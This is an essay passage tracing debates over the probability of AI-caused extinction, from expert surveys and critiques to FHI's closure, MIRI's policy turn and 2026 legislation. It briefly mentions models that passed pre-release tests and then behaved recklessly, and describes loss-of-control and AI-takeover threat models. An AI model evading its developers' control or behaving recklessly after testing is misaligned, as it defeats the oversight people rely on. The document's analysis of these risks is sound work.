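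### Why people go on estimating

Grace defends the forecasts mainly by arguing that guessing is unavoidable. A government that rushes a technology or regulates it is already guessing how much harm it will do, and stating the guess makes it easier to criticise. She doesn't think the forecasts are very reliable, and would rather people investigate further than act on the exact figures.

This works well for cheap decisions. Bostrom had said that even 1% would deserve very serious attention, and a research budget would make sense at 0.12% too. It works much less well for expensive ones. Suppose a disaster would kill all 8.2 billion people, and that delay could remove the risk entirely but would also postpone a technology able to prevent the 170,000 deaths that occur every day, as in Bostrom's 2026 paper. Counting only those deaths, a 0.12% risk would justify waiting about 58 days:

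0.0012 × 8,200,000,000 / 170,000 ≈ 58

A 20% risk would justify about 26 years. The two sides of the 2022–23 debate could agree on funding safety research and still disagree completely about whether to stop building AI.

### Whose future is at risk

Other critics object to the assumptions behind the estimates. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at FHI and at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticized the field's "techno-utopian approach". They traced it to transhumanism, a form of utilitarianism that adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and the belief that the far future matters most. Few people hold all of these views. They argued that if existential risk means losing a future that only a small group wants, that group is deciding for everyone what counts as a catastrophe. They also worried that such enormous stakes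 could seem to excuse dangerous measures, including mass surveillance.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went further in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and argued that these movements' hopes for superior future beings descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the same ideas inspired both the companies racing to build general AI and the people warning about it. They recommended building narrow systems for defined purposes, arguing that nobody can test a system meant to do everything.

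Cremer and Kemp's criticism fits the early texts. Bostrom's 2002 definition counted humanity staying as it is as a failure, and his argument for haste largely assumed that a posthuman future would be valuable. The criticism fits the later probability estimates less well, because Grace's question was about extinction or losing all power, and people can want to avoid either without having an opinion about posthumans. The genealogy in Gebru and Torres's 2024 article proves less than it seems to, since an argument can be sound whatever its origins. The people they group together also now disagree bitterly about whether to speed up AI or stop it.

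These answers don't refute Cremer and Kemp's point about democracy. Asking AI researchers how likely they think a disaster is doesn't measure how much risk everyone else is willing to accept.

### From one sentence to ten per cent

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) records that it called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

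The sentence follows Bostrom's method of listing AI as one of several threats. It contains no probability, mechanism or remedy, which made it easy to sign. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. The signatures show how respectable the worry had become, but very little about how likely the signers thought extinction was.

By September 2026, people inside AI companies were giving probability estimates in public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

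Hubinger's number is far more alarming than the surveys' 5% because it covers a shorter period. A steady 10% per decade would add up to more than 50% by 2100, though nobody expects the risk to be steady. The number is also one man's opinion, and he gave no calculation for it. He then wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. This is more useful to a sceptic because it is a claim about the state of a design problem, which other researchers can dispute with evidence.

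Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), also warned of the danger, without giving a probability. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

### The end of FHI

FHI, which had done most to make such estimates respectable, no longer existed by then. Oxford had closed it on 16 April 2024. In its farewell notice, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. In 2020 the faculty had stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts. Oxford's only explanation was that it had decided on closure after one of its regular reviews of how best to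 organise its research. It praised FHI's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work.

Bostrom called the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) "death by bureaucracy" in *The Guardian*. Sandberg's history of the institute gives the example of an administrator who invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the labour of reading and writing 308 emails, the number needed to get one small, already approved grant into the institute's account. But Sandberg also admitted that FHI had invested too little in university politics and in its relationship with the faculty.

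Some people linked the closure to a 1996 email in which Bostrom used a racial slur and made a claim about race and intelligence. He had sent it to the Extropians list, and he apologised for it in January 2023. The university investigated and, according to a letter Bostrom published, concluded that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. The affair hurt the institute's reputation, but it can't have caused a hiring freeze that began three years before the apology.

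Neither side described the closure as a judgment on existential risk, though Oxford's account is too vague to rule out many explanations. FHI's work had already begun to move outside the university in 2021, when its AI policy group became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Oxford's name had helped get the ideas published in 2008, but they no longer depended on it by 2024.

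### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI lasted longer but gave up most of the work it had been founded to do. In late 2020 it told supporters that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely fallen short of its hopes. Yudkowsky grew steadily more pessimistic, and in March 2023 he wrote in *Time* that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of technical research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

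This reversed the institute's 2012 shift to research. It also reversed Yudkowsky's position from 2008, when he preferred a local strategy to plans that need everyone's cooperation. MIRI now wanted nearly everyone to cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), a *New York Times* bestseller. They dropped the hand-written supergoal of 2001. Modern AI, they wrote, is grown instead of crafted, and training gives it drives that nobody chose. They compared this to evolution, which "trained" people to seek out energy-rich food, only for people to invent sweeteners with no energy in them. They argued that a superintelligence's preferences might be just as loosely connected to its training, and that a world arranged to satisfy them would have no place for humans.

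Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. David Shariatmadari in *The Guardian* found it clear, though hard to accept, while Stephen Marche in *The New York Times* compared it to a Scientology manual. The more useful criticism came from people who already took the danger seriously. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, pointed out that the argument still depends on a sudden jump in ability, after which lessons from weaker systems stop applying, and that the book hardly defends this assumption. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was misleading because AI developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their systems, test them in unusual situations and change their methods when the systems misbehave.

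Both objections are strong against the certainty in the title, but they leave ample room for a serious risk, since the catalogue of incidents in 2026 includes models that passed their pre-release tests and then behaved recklessly. Yudkowsky has never much liked putting odds on extinction, but "everyone dies" is still a probability estimate, and it is less cautious than Ord's.

MIRI's policy staff have been more willing to cite other people's probability estimates. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and track the chips used for it. As evidence of the danger, it cites Bengio's 20% estimate, Dario Amodei's 10–25% estimate that something will go catastrophically wrong, Grace's survey and the 2023 statement. This is the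 style of argument used in existential risk studies, whereas MIRI had started with a catalogue of design faults.

### What policymakers took up

By autumn 2026, the risk of extinction from AI had become an ordinary political subject. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in September that about two-thirds of those polled saw at least a moderate risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Grace's 2023 survey asked a different question, and only about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic.

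Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to pause AI development until safeguards exist and to ban superintelligence. More than two-thirds of voters agreed with the plan in a poll that Common Dreams reported. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, so the results of these polls also depend on how the questions are worded.

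Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied for the Trump administration that a pause was impossible "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Someone who thinks the danger is serious could still make this objection. Yudkowsky made the same objection in 2008 to any plan that fails if a single party defects.

California's 2025 act on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include a model helping with biological weapons or evading its developer's control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks for companies to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

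These are lists of threats, like Bostrom's, but their thresholds are low enough for a court or regulator to apply, and they don't estimate the probability of extinction. The failures that Yudkowsky catalogued appear mostly as a single entry, "loss of control". In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies expressed a similar concern, warning that automated research might accelerate AI "beyond our ability to understand or control" it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down, but didn't mention extinction or give any odds.
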